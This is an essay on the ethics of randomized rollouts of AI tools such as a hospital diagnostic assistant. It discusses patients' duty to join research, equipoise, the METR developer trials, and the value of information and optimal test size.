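Codes of research ethics have never emphasised a duty on patients to take part in research. Faden and colleagues defend such a duty by appealing to what they call a norm of common purpose. They argue that everyone has an interest in a health system that provides good care at a bearable cost, that nobody can secure this alone, and that a system can't learn efficiently from a small and unusual fraction of its patients. They conclude that nearly everyone should contribute. Zondag, Groenhof and colleagues (2023) raise a related concern about heart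 care in *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias*. If hospitals ask each patient for consent, the people who agree may differ from those who don't, and care may suffer.

The second argument is reciprocity. Patients today benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so they should contribute proportionally in return. Faden and her colleagues quote the philosopher David Hume: "I receive the benefits of society, and therefore ought to promote its interest." They add that paying fees or taxes doesn't meet this obligation, because money can't replace information about how treatments work in actual patients.

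Under this duty, patients probably ought to let a hospital include them in a disease registry, study their records with names removed, or interview them about their care, if the work is likely to improve care and the data are secure. They have no duty to enter a trial of an experimental device, and researchers must tell them so. A randomized rollout of an AI assistant falls somewhere between these cases. The framework defines the duty as covering activities that are acceptable without patients' express consent, so someone has to judge the rollout acceptable on grounds other than the duty before it applies.

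Faden's group pair the duty with openness. A hospital would post notices in waiting rooms, list current studies on its website and report what it changed as a result. It would ask for consent whenever a study might worsen care or add burdens. But they also make participation in routine learning a condition of being a patient there, so someone with no other hospital nearby has little choice.

### Whose side is the doctor on?

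Medical ethicists long assumed that combining research with care must sacrifice current patients' interests to benefit future ones. In 2011, Emily Largent, Steven Joffe and Franklin Miller argued instead that integration could improve care for both groups. Joffe and Largent later reconsidered a related rule with Stephanie Morain in *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent*. The rule says that doctors shouldn't ask their own patients to enter their studies, and they explain that it reflects the view that a doctor and an investigator have different commitments to the same person.

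People who favour integration can keep the distinction between research and practice, as Miller did. In *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, Brody and Miller (2013) welcome learning health systems and want to remove needless regulation. But they object that Faden's group ignore the relationship between doctor and patient, which differs from the one between investigator and subject. They also say some of the group's arguments resemble the confusions in research ethics before *The Belmont Report*.

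*Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise* (Jansen, 2024) offers the most developed version of this objection. Jansen writes that an activity may have several purposes, but its "orienting purpose" is the one that takes priority when they conflict. In care, that is the patient's benefit, and in research it is knowledge. If a patient in a trial develops a side effect that nobody else has, a doctor would normally change the drug, but the trial's rules may forbid this because it would spoil the comparison. Patients who mistake research for treatment (the "therapeutic misconception") won't expect such a conflict. If hospitals stop separating research from treatment, more patients may make that mistake.

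The framework offers a partial answer because it keeps the duties to provide optimal care and to respect clinical judgement. Faden and colleagues add that judgement deserves less deference where there is little evidence, as when a doctor favours one standard blood-pressure drug over another. Ordinary care is also less personal than it seems, since insurers limit which drugs doctors may prescribe and a patient's treatment can depend on which surgeon is available. These replies work only for studies that leave doctors free to act. Because the obligations aren't ranked, a patient also can't know beforehand whether the duty to learn will override the duty to provide optimal care.

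Jansen proposes keeping two standards of consent and deciding which one each study must meet. She imagines two hospitals that each use a different standard treatment for the same condition, with no evidence that either is better. If they pool their results, nothing changes for any patient, so ordinary medical consent is still enough. She thinks it is also enough for a trial that randomly assigns patients to established treatments but lets doctors switch whenever a patient's interests require it. In both cases, the hospitals should still tell patients about the study.

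Doctors in the 40 clinics can ignore the assistant's suggestions, which protects their loyalty to the patient. But because the assistant is not an established treatment, it more closely resembles another of Jansen's cases, in which everyone gets standard care and some people also get something experimental. She urges caution in that case because patients may have their own reasons to want one option or the other, and she suspects that most such trials need the more demanding kind of consent. By her standard, the hospital group can't justify light consent just because everyone gets at least usual care.

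### Consent, shared benefits and convenient labels

According to the Hastings Center, some commentators in the special report worried that a patient's duty to contribute would exempt too many studies from voluntary consent and committee review. Faden's group reply that the duty covers only studies that respect patients' rights and interests, and that riskier work would still need express consent. This makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. A person's duty to give to charity doesn't entitle a charity to take money from their account. Faden's group need a further premise to get from "patients ought to take part" to "the hospital need not ask them", and making participation a condition of care assumes that premise without defending it.

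Goldstein and colleagues see no compelling justification for the patient's duty. A hospital can often do without it, because ethics committees can already waive consent for some low-risk studies on grounds unrelated to what patients owe.

Reciprocity also depends on the benefits coming back to those who contribute. A patient may give data for years, then lose insurance cover and never receive the improved care. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Jansen quotes, thought it unfair to burden some people with experiments when they "do not share fully in the benefits". The framework's safeguards against this include a presumption against any study whose burdens fall mainly on disadvantaged patients, and an expectation that hospitals will change their practice in response to results. *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems* (Califf, Faden and colleagues, 2023)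 likewise ties the value of trials in everyday care to a cycle in which knowledge and care improve each other.

*Genomic testing in healthcare* raises the question of who decides what a health system learns and whether the benefits justify the burdens. The paper agrees with Kass and Faden that respect for patients involves more than consent forms, and it counts putting the results into practice as part of that respect. A hospital that does not act on its findings therefore has a weak claim on its patients' help.

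The framework has a gap concerning the burdens on staff, whose behaviour changes first when a hospital tests a new routine.

Two Norwegian hospitals, for example, introduced a 20-item safety checklist for operations, and five surgical specialties adopted it in random order. The ethics committee advised that using routine, anonymized patient data counted as service improvement and needed no further approval or patient consent. Goldstein and colleagues disagree because the trial trained surgeons to work differently and had nurses record whether they complied, which made the surgeons research participants. Employees can find it hard to refuse to take part. Faden's group asks for respect for clinicians' judgement, but only because it serves patients. A trial of the assistant could similarly show which doctors miss diagnoses, and the hospital group would need to decide who may see that information.

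The Norwegian case also illustrates the fear that a hospital can call research "learning" to escape review. Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* warns that redefining research will exempt some activities from its ethical standards, and that this is especially worrying when an institution has a stake in the result. Faden's group can answer that because research brings extra oversight and practice doesn't, hospitals already have a reason to redesign projects so that they won't be classified as research, even if this makes the projects less rigorous. The group's framework would apply the same questions to every learning activity, whether or not it is classified as research.

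That reply about labels is good, but somebody independent still has to ask the questions, and the 2013 paper left the design of oversight to later work. Goldstein's team describe one proposal in which a panel of investigators and former participants would read a one-page summary, then approve the project or send it on for fuller review. They would instead keep ethics committees in charge of anything that meets the definition of research on people, with quicker review for low-risk projects. Their arrangement is safer for a hospital group that has already bought its assistant and hopes it will work.

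### Which premises carry over to AI deployers

Critics have weakened the case for the patient's duty more than the case for the institution's. Brody and Miller support learning health systems, and even *The Belmont Report*, which Jansen defends on this point, calls for early formal research on radically new procedures. Both sides' views therefore imply that a hospital that deploys an AI assistant has a duty to learn. The hospital owes its patients good care, and buying the software from another company doesn't pass that obligation to the seller.

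The argument from control applies to software companies at least as well as to hospitals. A company decides who gets a new version and when, and it holds the records of how people use it. For the assistant, the vendor and the hospital group each have part of this control. The vendor may know how often doctors accept a suggestion, but only the hospital group knows whether the patient came back two weeks later. Neither could do the whole study alone, so the duty would fall on both.

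The argument from a duty of care is harder to extend to general chatbots. Faden and colleagues apply the duty to learn to businesses, including drug companies and private hospitals. A firm that sells diagnostic software to clinics is in much the same position as a drug company. But a firm that offers a general chatbot has not undertaken to treat anyone, even if many of its users ask about their symptoms. It still shouldn't expose them to a serious harm that it could easily have discovered, but that supports only a duty to check for harm, not the continuous effort at improvement that a hospital owes its patients.

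The patient's duty to contribute is the part of the argument that applies least well to software users. The appeal to common purpose requires an institution that everyone depends on and that shares what it learns, as a public health service can. A software company may keep its results secret, or use them to raise revenue in ways that don't benefit its users. Those users have usually already given the company money or data, and reciprocity doesn't require them to contribute again for knowledge they will never see. So a company can have a duty to learn even if its users have no duty to help, in which case the company has to keep the burden of its tests very small or ask people to take part.

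The hospital group falls between these cases, because what it learns may also improve a product the vendor sells elsewhere. Patients could reasonably accept this if other hospitals' patients also benefited from the findings. The group can make that more likely by making the right to publish the results a condition of signing the contract.

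## How much uncertainty makes random assignment fair

A duty to learn doesn't entitle a hospital to give some patients care it knows is worse. If the hospital group draws lots to decide when each of its 40 clinics gets the assistant, patients at the late clinics go without it for months, and patients at the early clinics suffer first if it turns out to be harmful. Research ethicists have mostly defended such lotteries by arguing that they are fair when nobody knows which group will be better off. They disagree about who has to be uncertain, and about what.

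### One doctor's doubt and a profession's disagreement

In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman wrote about a dilemma that troubled doctors who ran trials. A doctor owes each patient the treatment she thinks best, but a randomized trial assigns treatments by chance. So it seems she can't honestly offer her patients a place in a trial unless she has no idea which treatment is better.

Charles Fried had accepted roughly that conclusion in 1974, when he brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics. In *Equipoise*, the philosopher Alex London (2020) explains that Fried's version allows a doctor to enrol a patient only if the treatments are equally good once she has weighed each one's possible benefits and harms by their likelihood. If two drugs each help 75% of patients but one helps them more, she must prescribe that one.

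Such an exact balance is rare, so few trials could start under Fried's rule, and fewer still could finish. Suppose a doctor begins with no preference, and after 20 patients, seven out of ten have recovered on drug A and six out of ten on drug B. Luck could easily produce that gap, but it would give her a slight preference for drug A, and she would have to stop the trial. London also points out that the trials that could run to the end under this rule are the ones that compare treatments already known to be equally good, which teach doctors almost nothing.

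Freedman's solution was to look for uncertainty in the profession instead of in one doctor's mind. He defined clinical equipoise as honest professional disagreement among expert clinicians about the preferred treatment. London imagines a condition for which some experts firmly favour the standard treatment and others firmly favour a new one. Fried would forbid a trial because no individual expert is undecided. But patients would still get one treatment or the other, depending on where they live, what their insurance covers and who is on call. Forbidding the trial protects none of them, and it stops the experts from finding out which side is right.

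This kind of disagreement is stable enough for a trial to finish. One extra recovery won't, and shouldn't, change the mind of a doctor who has good reasons to favour drug B. Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, add that early trends in a trial often vanish later. They think a trial may continue until its results would convince the profession at large, which usually happens only near the planned end.

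Freedman also required that the trial be designed so that its result could reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement, a condition people often forget. Even a deep division over the assistant wouldn't justify a lottery between just two clinics, because so small a trial would be unlikely to settle it.

Equipoise doesn't require experts to split evenly. The philosopher Douglas MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, writes that it can exist when 70% of experts favour one option, or when all of them are 60% confident in it. Nobody has fixed the percentage at which it ends. London asks whether at least a "reasonable minority" of informed experts would still recommend the other option, so the quality of the dissenters' reasons matters as well as their number.

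### Does equipoise confuse research with treatment?

According to Binik and colleagues, Franklin Miller and Howard Brody would abandon Freedman's concept of equipoise because they think research and medical care have different goals and need different rules. In their view, equipoise wrongly assumes that an investigator owes the participant the best available treatment, as if the investigator were acting as the participant's doctor. They later criticised Faden's framework for what they saw as a similar mistake, ignoring the relationship between doctor and patient.

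Many trials include extra scans or blood tests that serve only the research, and experts are certain that these don't benefit the patient. Defenders of equipoise usually let ethics committees weigh the risks of these procedures against the value of the knowledge. This supports the critics of equipoise, who ask why committees shouldn't weigh every risk in a trial that way.

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer replied that some norms, such as the prohibition of fraud, apply to every activity. They also thought it undesirable to ask doctors to set aside their obligations whenever a patient joins a study. Their reply is good when the investigator is a doctor, but weaker for a staged rollout, where a manager or software engineer who has no patients may choose the order in which clinics get the system.

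London agrees with the critics that the doctor's role is the wrong foundation, but he keeps equipoise. If the rule depended on that role, the same study with the same risks would be acceptable or not depending on whether a physician or a psychologist led it. He starts instead from a principle of equal concern. A study must not undermine anyone's standing as the moral equal of the other participants and of the people it is supposed to help. He then sets three requirements:

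- The risks must be no greater than the study needs in order to fill a gap in what a health system, or another social system, knows.
- If illness or a similar threat endangers a participant's basic interests, that person must get care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would consider the best for them.
- Any risk to basic interests that brings the participant no benefit must stay within the limits that society accepts for comparable public service, such as the work of paramedics and volunteer firefighters.

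London defines basic interests as the capacities and freedoms that anyone needs to form and pursue a plan of life. Researchers may give a placebo to people with mild hay fever, even though effective remedies exist, because the condition doesn't threaten these interests. They may not give one to people with a dangerous infection. The same distinction applies to rollouts in the 40 clinics. A new appointment page may delay patients by a few minutes, but a diagnostic assistant can affect whether a doctor finds a cancer, so the experts' opinion of the assistant matters much more.

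London also applies the test to each individual. Experts might disagree about whether the assistant is safe for adults but agree that it is unsafe for newborns. The group may then assign the assistant to clinics at random, but must not use it for newborns at any of them. Miller and Brody's alternative does not itself set this limit. If every risk can be weighed against the value of the knowledge, a useful enough trial could justify giving some people treatment that everyone knows is worse. London's version is the better basis for AI rollouts because it protects people from that, and it applies whoever is in charge.

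### Policy equipoise

A rollout across 40 clinics is more like a public programme than a prescription. MacKay (2018), in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, adapts equipoise to such programmes. His main case is Homebase, a New York City scheme that helped households at risk of homelessness with things like rent arrears and legal referrals. In 2010 the city enrolled 415 households in a trial and gave help to 208 of them, chosen at random. Critics objected that the scheme already worked, so it was wrong to refuse the other 207.

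MacKay's principle of policy equipoise says that a government may run or authorise such a trial only if every arm meets one of two conditions:

1. Policy experts reasonably disagree about whether it is more effective than the best proven, attainable and sustainable policy, or have no evidence either way.
2. They know that it is more effective than that policy.

A policy is attainable and sustainable if it respects people's rights and the government could keep it going for as long as necessary while raising and spending money justly. The comparator is therefore the policy people ought to have, which may be better than their current one. MacKay bases this standard on governments' duties of justice to their residents, because the social scientists who run policy trials have no patients.

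Whether the Homebase trial was fair depends largely on the comparator. Some evidence supported the scheme, including an earlier non-randomized comparison in which shelter entries rose more slowly in districts that had it. The city was turning away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money. If a just budget would have covered everyone and experts couldn't reasonably doubt that Homebase worked, the city owed those 207 households the help and the trial wronged them. If the city could not afford to cover everyone, and no affordable alternative was known to work, the trial was compatible with policy equipoise. MacKay does not reach a verdict. A hospital group faces the same question when it says it "can't" afford to give the assistant to everyone.

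Experts can be sure that money, medicine or bed nets are good for people and still disagree about how to deliver them. Equipoise therefore has a place in studies of social programmes, though some critics think the known benefits rule it out. The economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly assigned 16 Kenyan prenatal clinics to offer insecticide-treated bed nets either free or at one of several heavily subsidized prices. Nobody doubted that the nets prevented malaria. But Jeffrey Sachs argued that free nets would reach the most people, while William Easterly argued that people might use a net more if they had paid for it. The World Health Organization agreed with Sachs, and a large nonprofit agreed with Easterly. More women took and used the nets when they were free.

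That disagreement is a good reason to think the women at those 16 clinics were treated fairly. It is a weaker defence of how patients were treated at the four control clinics, which had no highly subsidized nets, unless those patients could have expected none without the trial. It also doesn't show that the trial was acceptable in other respects, such as consent, because equipoise is relevant only to complaints about who got what.

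The complaint can also come from people who think everyone should get the same thing, who may include some of the participants who disliked Meyer's experiments. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, answers them with an example. Experts expect policies A and B each to produce a benefit of 6, but A would actually produce 8. A trial leaves some people with 8 and others with 6. Imposing B on everyone removes that inequality, but it helps nobody and leaves some people worse off than under the trial. MacKay concludes that a trial in equipoise treats people equally in the sense that matters, because it gives them roughly equal prospects at the start.

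Binik's team respond similarly to the worry that control groups in cluster trials answer questionnaires and get only usual care in return. If experts would disagree about whether the new intervention is better, getting usual care doesn't put the control group at a disadvantage. Answering questionnaires is still a burden, though, and uncertainty about the intervention doesn't justify unnecessary questionnaires.

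### When there isn't enough to go round

In 2018 MacKay treated equipoise as a requirement. By 2020 he thought it was enough to make random assignment fair but not always necessary, because a lottery can also be a fair way to allocate something scarce. He draws on the political theorist Peter Stone, who argues that lotteries are useful because they keep reasons out of a decision. This helps when no good reasons are left for choosing one person over another, as when several people have equally strong claims to something only one can have. It also prevents an official from choosing for bad reasons.

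Mexico did this with Progresa, a programme that paid poor mothers whose children attended school. The government randomly chose 314 of 495 poor rural communities to start in 1998 and added the other 181 in 2000. Suppose it already had good evidence that the payments would help. Then it couldn't claim to be uncertain which communities had the better deal. It could still defend the lottery, MacKay argues, on these conditions:

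- The shortage is real, and nobody waits longer than it requires.
- The people in the lottery have equally strong claims.
- The trial doesn't reduce anyone's chance below what their claim deserves, including people outside it.
- Nobody gets anything worse than the existing policy.

Suppose the hospital group can train staff at only four clinics a month. It could then fairly draw lots for the order in which its 40 clinics get the assistant over ten months, even if it knew that the assistant helped. The limit on training would not justify stretching the rollout to two years to get cleaner statistics. If three clinics had no experienced doctor and needed the assistant far more, the group should serve those three first and randomize the other 37.

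These conditions apply only if people already have a claim to the benefit. Ontario's 2018 guaranteed-income pilot offered a random group of poor residents much larger payments than the province normally made. MacKay doubts that anyone had a right to those payments, since it was unclear whether the province could afford them for everyone. Ontario therefore had more freedom to choose who got them, though it still couldn't favour people on grounds such as race. Early access to a feature that no patient needs is a similar case.

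MacKay recognises that his conditions would block some valuable studies. His first response is "tough", though he allows that a large benefit might occasionally outweigh a minor unfairness.

### Applying the test to an AI system

A deployer first has to decide whose opinion counts. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (2024), a study of investigators who ran trials of AI for diabetic eye disease, describes AI as both a cognitive tool and a change to the workflow. The engineers who built a system may know little about how it affects clinicians' thinking or workflow in a busy clinic. A hospital group deploying one should ask clinicians who treat similar patients, nurses who know how the clinic runs, and researchers who have studied doctors using such tools. It should ask for their evidence as well as their opinions. Binik and colleagues treat equipoise as a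 standard of evidence, under which an ethics committee asks whether experts would disagree if they all knew the evidence. This matters for AI because a confident consensus can form before anyone has run a good study.

Comparing the assistant with what the clinics do now is not enough if a cheap checklist is already known to prevent many of the same missed diagnoses and the group could introduce it everywhere. Patients at the late clinics would then have a claim to the checklist while they wait. The comparator should also be realistic. London points out that a treatment for Ebola in West Africa does not have to match the best intensive care unit in the world, because patients there could not have had that care. Similarly, a rural clinic doesn't have to compare its AI assistant with a round-the-clock specialist whom nobody can recruit.

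Good benchmark scores, which most AI systems have, can leave uncertainty about a system's effects, even if its developers say otherwise. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) explains why such scores often exaggerate the benefit to patients. Many studies compare an algorithm with doctors who see only an image, without the patient's history or test results. The studies often include very few doctors, with a median of four in one review. They also test systems against doctors when the systems will be used to assist them. The score may also measure the wrong thing, since software that finds more tiny growths in the bowel could prevent cancers or could lead to needless surgery. For childhood cataracts, an early study found an advantage for AI, but a later randomized trial found the system less accurate than senior consultants.

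The people in Bean's study gained nothing from models that did well on their own, and doctors can also gain little from such models. Dirnagl (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, describes an earlier trial in which a chatbot working alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 74% without it and 76% with it.

Benchmarks can sometimes end equipoise. If a system misses one heart attack in five on a fair test and doctors are expected to rely on it, no sensible expert would recommend it, so a trial is unnecessary. A very large benefit could also be obvious without a randomized comparison. *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials* (Nix and Weijer, 2021) gives the example of Pasteur's rabies vaccine, which let most patients survive an infection that otherwise killed nearly everyone. Few AI assistants will have such a clear effect, because most patients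 in a clinic would recover anyway.

Developers and outside experts sometimes disagree about the tests themselves. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a paper in which general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialist tools, replied that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because of contamination, meaning that the questions may have been in a model's training data. When both sides have reasons that an informed outsider can check, a trial could settle this kind of dispute, and random assignment between the tools would be fair to patients.

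A developer's optimism alone doesn't create enough uncertainty to make random assignment fair. If every independent expert thinks an assistant is dangerous and only the company selling it disagrees, the company isn't a reasonable minority until it shows evidence that others can examine. It would also be dishonest to plead uncertainty while hiding test results that would resolve it. But if a vendor is sure its product works and outside experts doubt it, the vendor's certainty doesn't make a control group unfair. The hospital group should ask for the vendor's unpublished results, show them to people with no stake in the sale, and see whether the disagreement remains.

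### A tool that saves time but may erode skill

Many AI systems are better in one respect and possibly worse in another. Suppose good trials elsewhere have shown that an AI assistant saves each doctor 40 minutes a day, but nobody knows whether doctors who rely on it for a year become worse at diagnosing without it. That loss of skill would matter whenever the system was down or mistaken.

The concern is reasonable. Genin and Grote discuss a study in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with the help of AI. Less experienced dermatologists tended to accept advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they had been very confident. Experienced ones usually changed their minds only when unsure. On the rare occasions when they dropped a confident diagnosis for the AI's, the new one tended to be wrong. The study measured immediate deference, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill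 over time.

Whether the group may withhold the assistant at random depends on whether experts can call it better overall. MacKay compares three ways of deciding this:

| View | When one option is better | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | It is expected to do better on every outcome | Not better, since its effect on skill is unknown |
| Advantage | It is expected to do better on more outcomes | Better, by one known win to none |
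| Greatest value | It is expected to do more good overall, given how important each outcome is and how large the effects are | Depends on how the time saved compares with the possible loss of skill |

The dominance view makes it too easy to justify a trial, because a deployer can always add an outcome that nobody knows anything about. MacKay illustrates this with a Zambian programme that paid poor families about $12 a month. Researchers already knew that such payments improved food security and school enrolment but were unsure about children's health. Under the dominance view, the government could have withheld the money from some families at random even if it had enough for all of them. The advantage view avoids this problem, but it counts outcomes, so it treats 40 minutes of a doctor's day as equal to a missed cancer.

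Experts can reasonably disagree about whether the assistant is better overall, so a lottery is fair. MacKay's preferred position, the greatest value view, might seem to favour the assistant, because on that view adding an unknown outcome doesn't by itself change which option is better, and the time saved is known while the loss of skill isn't. But in the Zambian case MacKay also judged that the payments were unlikely to damage children's health enough to cancel their benefits. Nobody can yet say the same about the assistant. If doctors start to miss serious illnesses when it fails, the harm could easily outweigh the 40 minutes a day it saves.

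That conclusion would change if the doctors used the time saved to see patients who now wait weeks for an appointment, and if those waits were dangerous. MacKay suggests weighing these outcomes using theories of justice, surveys of the people affected and public deliberation, though he admits each has faults. Doctors in the 40 clinics would get most of the benefit from the time saved, while patients would suffer most of the harm from missed diagnoses, so the group shouldn't leave the weighing to its doctors.

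The rollout may not meet Freedman's second condition. If diagnostic skill fades over two years and the last clinic gets the assistant after ten months, the rollout can't answer the question that is supposed to justify it. The group could test doctors' unaided diagnoses at intervals and keep a few clinics waiting longer, as long as the experts still disagreed. Otherwise it should give limited training capacity as the reason for its lottery, not the worry about skills.

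### METR's developer trials

Uncertainty about AI can also change within months, as two trials by METR show. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economics experts had forecast a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

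If equipoise required open disagreement among experts, this trial might not have qualified, since nearly everyone expected AI to help. But they had little good evidence, and they were wrong about the tools and developers in the trial. This is a strong reason to examine the basis for experts' confidence.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied over 800 tasks. The estimates below are from METR (2026). Each has a confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

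| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so these figures alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thought AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates were too low. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

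Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three, an overall saving of 27.5%. If the developer submits only the seven, because doing any of the other three by hand would be miserable, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR also noted that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 had probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR called its data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

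Nix and Weijer think equipoise depends on the evidence about the treatments, while a patient's refusal to join a trial, whatever the reason, is a matter of consent. On that view, the refusals don't show that equipoise had ended, though some writers would take them that way. Nix and Weijer found similar reasoning in articles about Covid-19 trials, including one that treated patients' reluctance to risk a placebo as a sign that a study lacked equipoise. A treatment's popularity doesn't rule out equipoise either. Surgeons washed out arthritic knees for decades, but a placebo-controlled trial of the operation could still be justified because the evidence for it was in doubt.

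METR's first trial supports Nix and Weijer, because developers there misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points even after doing the work. But a programmer who has used a tool every day for months knows more about it than a patient knows about a new drug they hope will work. The tools had also improved by late 2025. When many such programmers turn down paid work to keep using a tool, outside experts should treat that as some evidence that it helps, but not as a measure of how much. People may also prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant, which is a benefit even if it saves no time.

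The refusals damaged METR's trial more directly by removing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so the trial could no longer settle how large the benefit was. It therefore failed Freedman's second condition, whether or not experts were still uncertain. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that might drive even more of them away.

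A hospital group can avoid part of this problem by randomizing early. Doctors at the late clinics would then be waiting for a tool they have never had, which is easier to accept than giving one up. If the group waits until most of its doctors rely on an assistant, it may find nobody willing to work without one. Some doctors at the late clinics may still ask for the tool early or use their own chatbot. The group should ask them what they have noticed, particularly if they think patients are being harmed. But their enthusiasm is much better evidence about how the tool affects their work than about whether patients have to come back within two weeks.

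## When the knowledge is worth the cost of a trial

A trial can be fair to everyone in it and still not be worth running. If the hospital group has signed a five-year contract for its assistant and would keep using the software whatever the results, a trial in its 40 clinics will do little for its patients. It would still take up staff time and might keep a useful tool out of some clinics for months. Decision theorists use "value of information" to mean how much better a choice is likely to turn out if the person choosing sees some evidence first. A trial is worth running when that value outweighs the trial's burdens.

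### What an answer is worth

Suppose the group thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant prevents 20 return visits per 1,000 patients and a 30% chance that it causes 10 extra ones. If the group has to decide today, it should switch the assistant on, because it can expect to prevent 11 return visits per 1,000 patients:

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11

If the group could learn the truth first, it would use the assistant only in the good case and could expect to prevent 0.7 × 20 = 14 return visits per 1,000 patients. Even a group that already favours the assistant could therefore expect to prevent 3 more return visits per 1,000 patients by learning the truth first.

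Now suppose the answer requires a trial with 20,000 patients, half of whom go without the assistant. Those 10,000 patients can expect 110 more return visits than they would have had with it. The trial's result can be expected to prevent 3 return visits per 1,000 later patients, so it takes about 37,000 later patients to offset the extra visits. A group should therefore run the trial if it will see 180,000 more patients before it replaces the assistant, but not if it will see only 10,000.

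Five quantities drive calculations like this one:

- **People eventually affected.** Only people whom the answer can still help count. With AI there may be fewer of them than a deployer expects, because the vendor may replace the model within months and the result may not apply to its successor.
- **Spread of plausible effects.** If the assistant could change no more than one return visit in 10,000, a wrong guess would cost very little.
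- **Noise in the outcome.** Patients return for many reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. The more their outcomes vary, the more patients the trial needs.
- **Cost of delay.** While a trial runs, some people go without a system that may be good for them.
- **Cost of reversal.** Withdrawing a system is expensive once staff have reorganised their work around it, so an answer is worth more before a full launch than after.

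### The best size for a test

*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) works out how many people a deployer should include in a test of two options before giving the winner to everyone else. If the test is too small, the deployer may choose the wrong option for everyone who comes later, but a test that is too large gives too many people the worse option and leaves too few to benefit from the result. The statisticians Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton analysed medical trials in much the same way in 1963.

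In Feit and Berman's model, each of N people will get one of two options. The deployer gives each option to n people, then gives the remaining N − 2n whichever did better. Individual outcomes vary around each option's average with standard deviation s. The deployer doesn't know either average and has no reason to favour one option, so it describes its uncertainty about each with the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ.

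People in the test can expect to do as well as if the deployer had picked one option blindly, so all the expected gain comes afterwards. With r = (s/σ)², the total gain over a blind choice is:

expected gain = (N − 2n) × (σ/√π) × √(n/(n + r))

N − 2n is the number of people left to benefit, and σ/√π is how much each of them would gain on average if the deployer knew the better option for certain. The square root is the fraction of that advantage that a test of this size secures. A larger test increases this fraction but leaves fewer people to benefit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two effects balance when

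4n(n + r) = r(N − 2n)

and solving for n gives the best number of people per arm:

n = √(rN/4 + (3r/4)²) − 3r/4

Take a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people have, such as solving a problem without further help. Its standard deviation is s = 0.5. Let σ = 0.01, which means that the two options will typically differ by about one percentage point. Then r = 2,500, and the model gives these results:

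| People affected | Best number per arm | Share of people in the test | Expected extra good outcomes | Chance of choosing the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 25% | 24 | 30% |
| 1 million | 23,200 | 4.6% | 5,100 | 10% |
| 100 million | 248,000 | 0.5% | 559,000 | 3% |

The best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a company with 100 million users needs to include only one in 200 of them. An organisation that serves 10,000 people would have to include a quarter of them and could expect only 24 extra good outcomes. If each trial costs $100,000 in staff time and analysis, the small organisation pays about $4,100 for each extra good outcome and the company pays about 18 cents. These figures support Meyer's point that the makers of digital products have less excuse for guessing.

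A 10% chance of choosing the worse option does less harm than it may seem to, because most of these mistakes happen when the two options are nearly equal. Feit and Berman compare their approach with a conventional significance test, using figures from 2,101 past website experiments. For a page with 100,000 expected visitors, their formula gives 2,284 people in each arm, and the conventional calculation gives 18,468. The larger test reduces the chance of choosing the worse page from 10% to 3.6%, but it produces 476 fewer clicks overall because more visitors see the worse page during the test. They also find that a test that is somewhat too large loses less than one that is too small by the same amount, so a deployer unsure about σ should include more people.

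AI rollouts can break several of the model's assumptions. The formula treats each person's outcome as independent, but patients in one clinic share doctors and routines. A thousand patients from one clinic therefore provide less information than a thousand from many clinics, so the trial needs more patients. The formula also assumes that results arrive before anyone else needs the system. If a loss of diagnostic skill takes two years to appear, the group has to treat two years' worth of patients without the answer. Finally, the formula assumes that switching is free, but a tiny advantage doesn't justify adopting the winner if that means retraining every doctor.

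Test groups of equal size are best only when the deployer expects both options to do equally well and is equally unsure about each. Feit and Berman also studied a retailer that expected customers to spend more if they got its catalogue. Out of 100,000 customers, 1,884 would get the catalogue in the best test and 588 would not. A deployer with good reason to expect an AI tool to help can learn a lot from a small control group.

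The formula also uses only the average effect. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025) warn in *Beyond ATE* that a good average can hide harm to some people, as when a new feature speeds up experienced users but drives newcomers away. A test large enough to compare averages may include too few elderly patients to show that the assistant works poorly for them.

Finally, N depends on who will see the results. If a hospital with 10,000 patients publishes findings that guide the care of a million people elsewhere, the best test has about 46,000 participants, so several hospitals would have to run it together. Their patients would take on any extra questionnaires or appointments for the benefit of patients elsewhere.

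### Dividing people when nobody knows the odds

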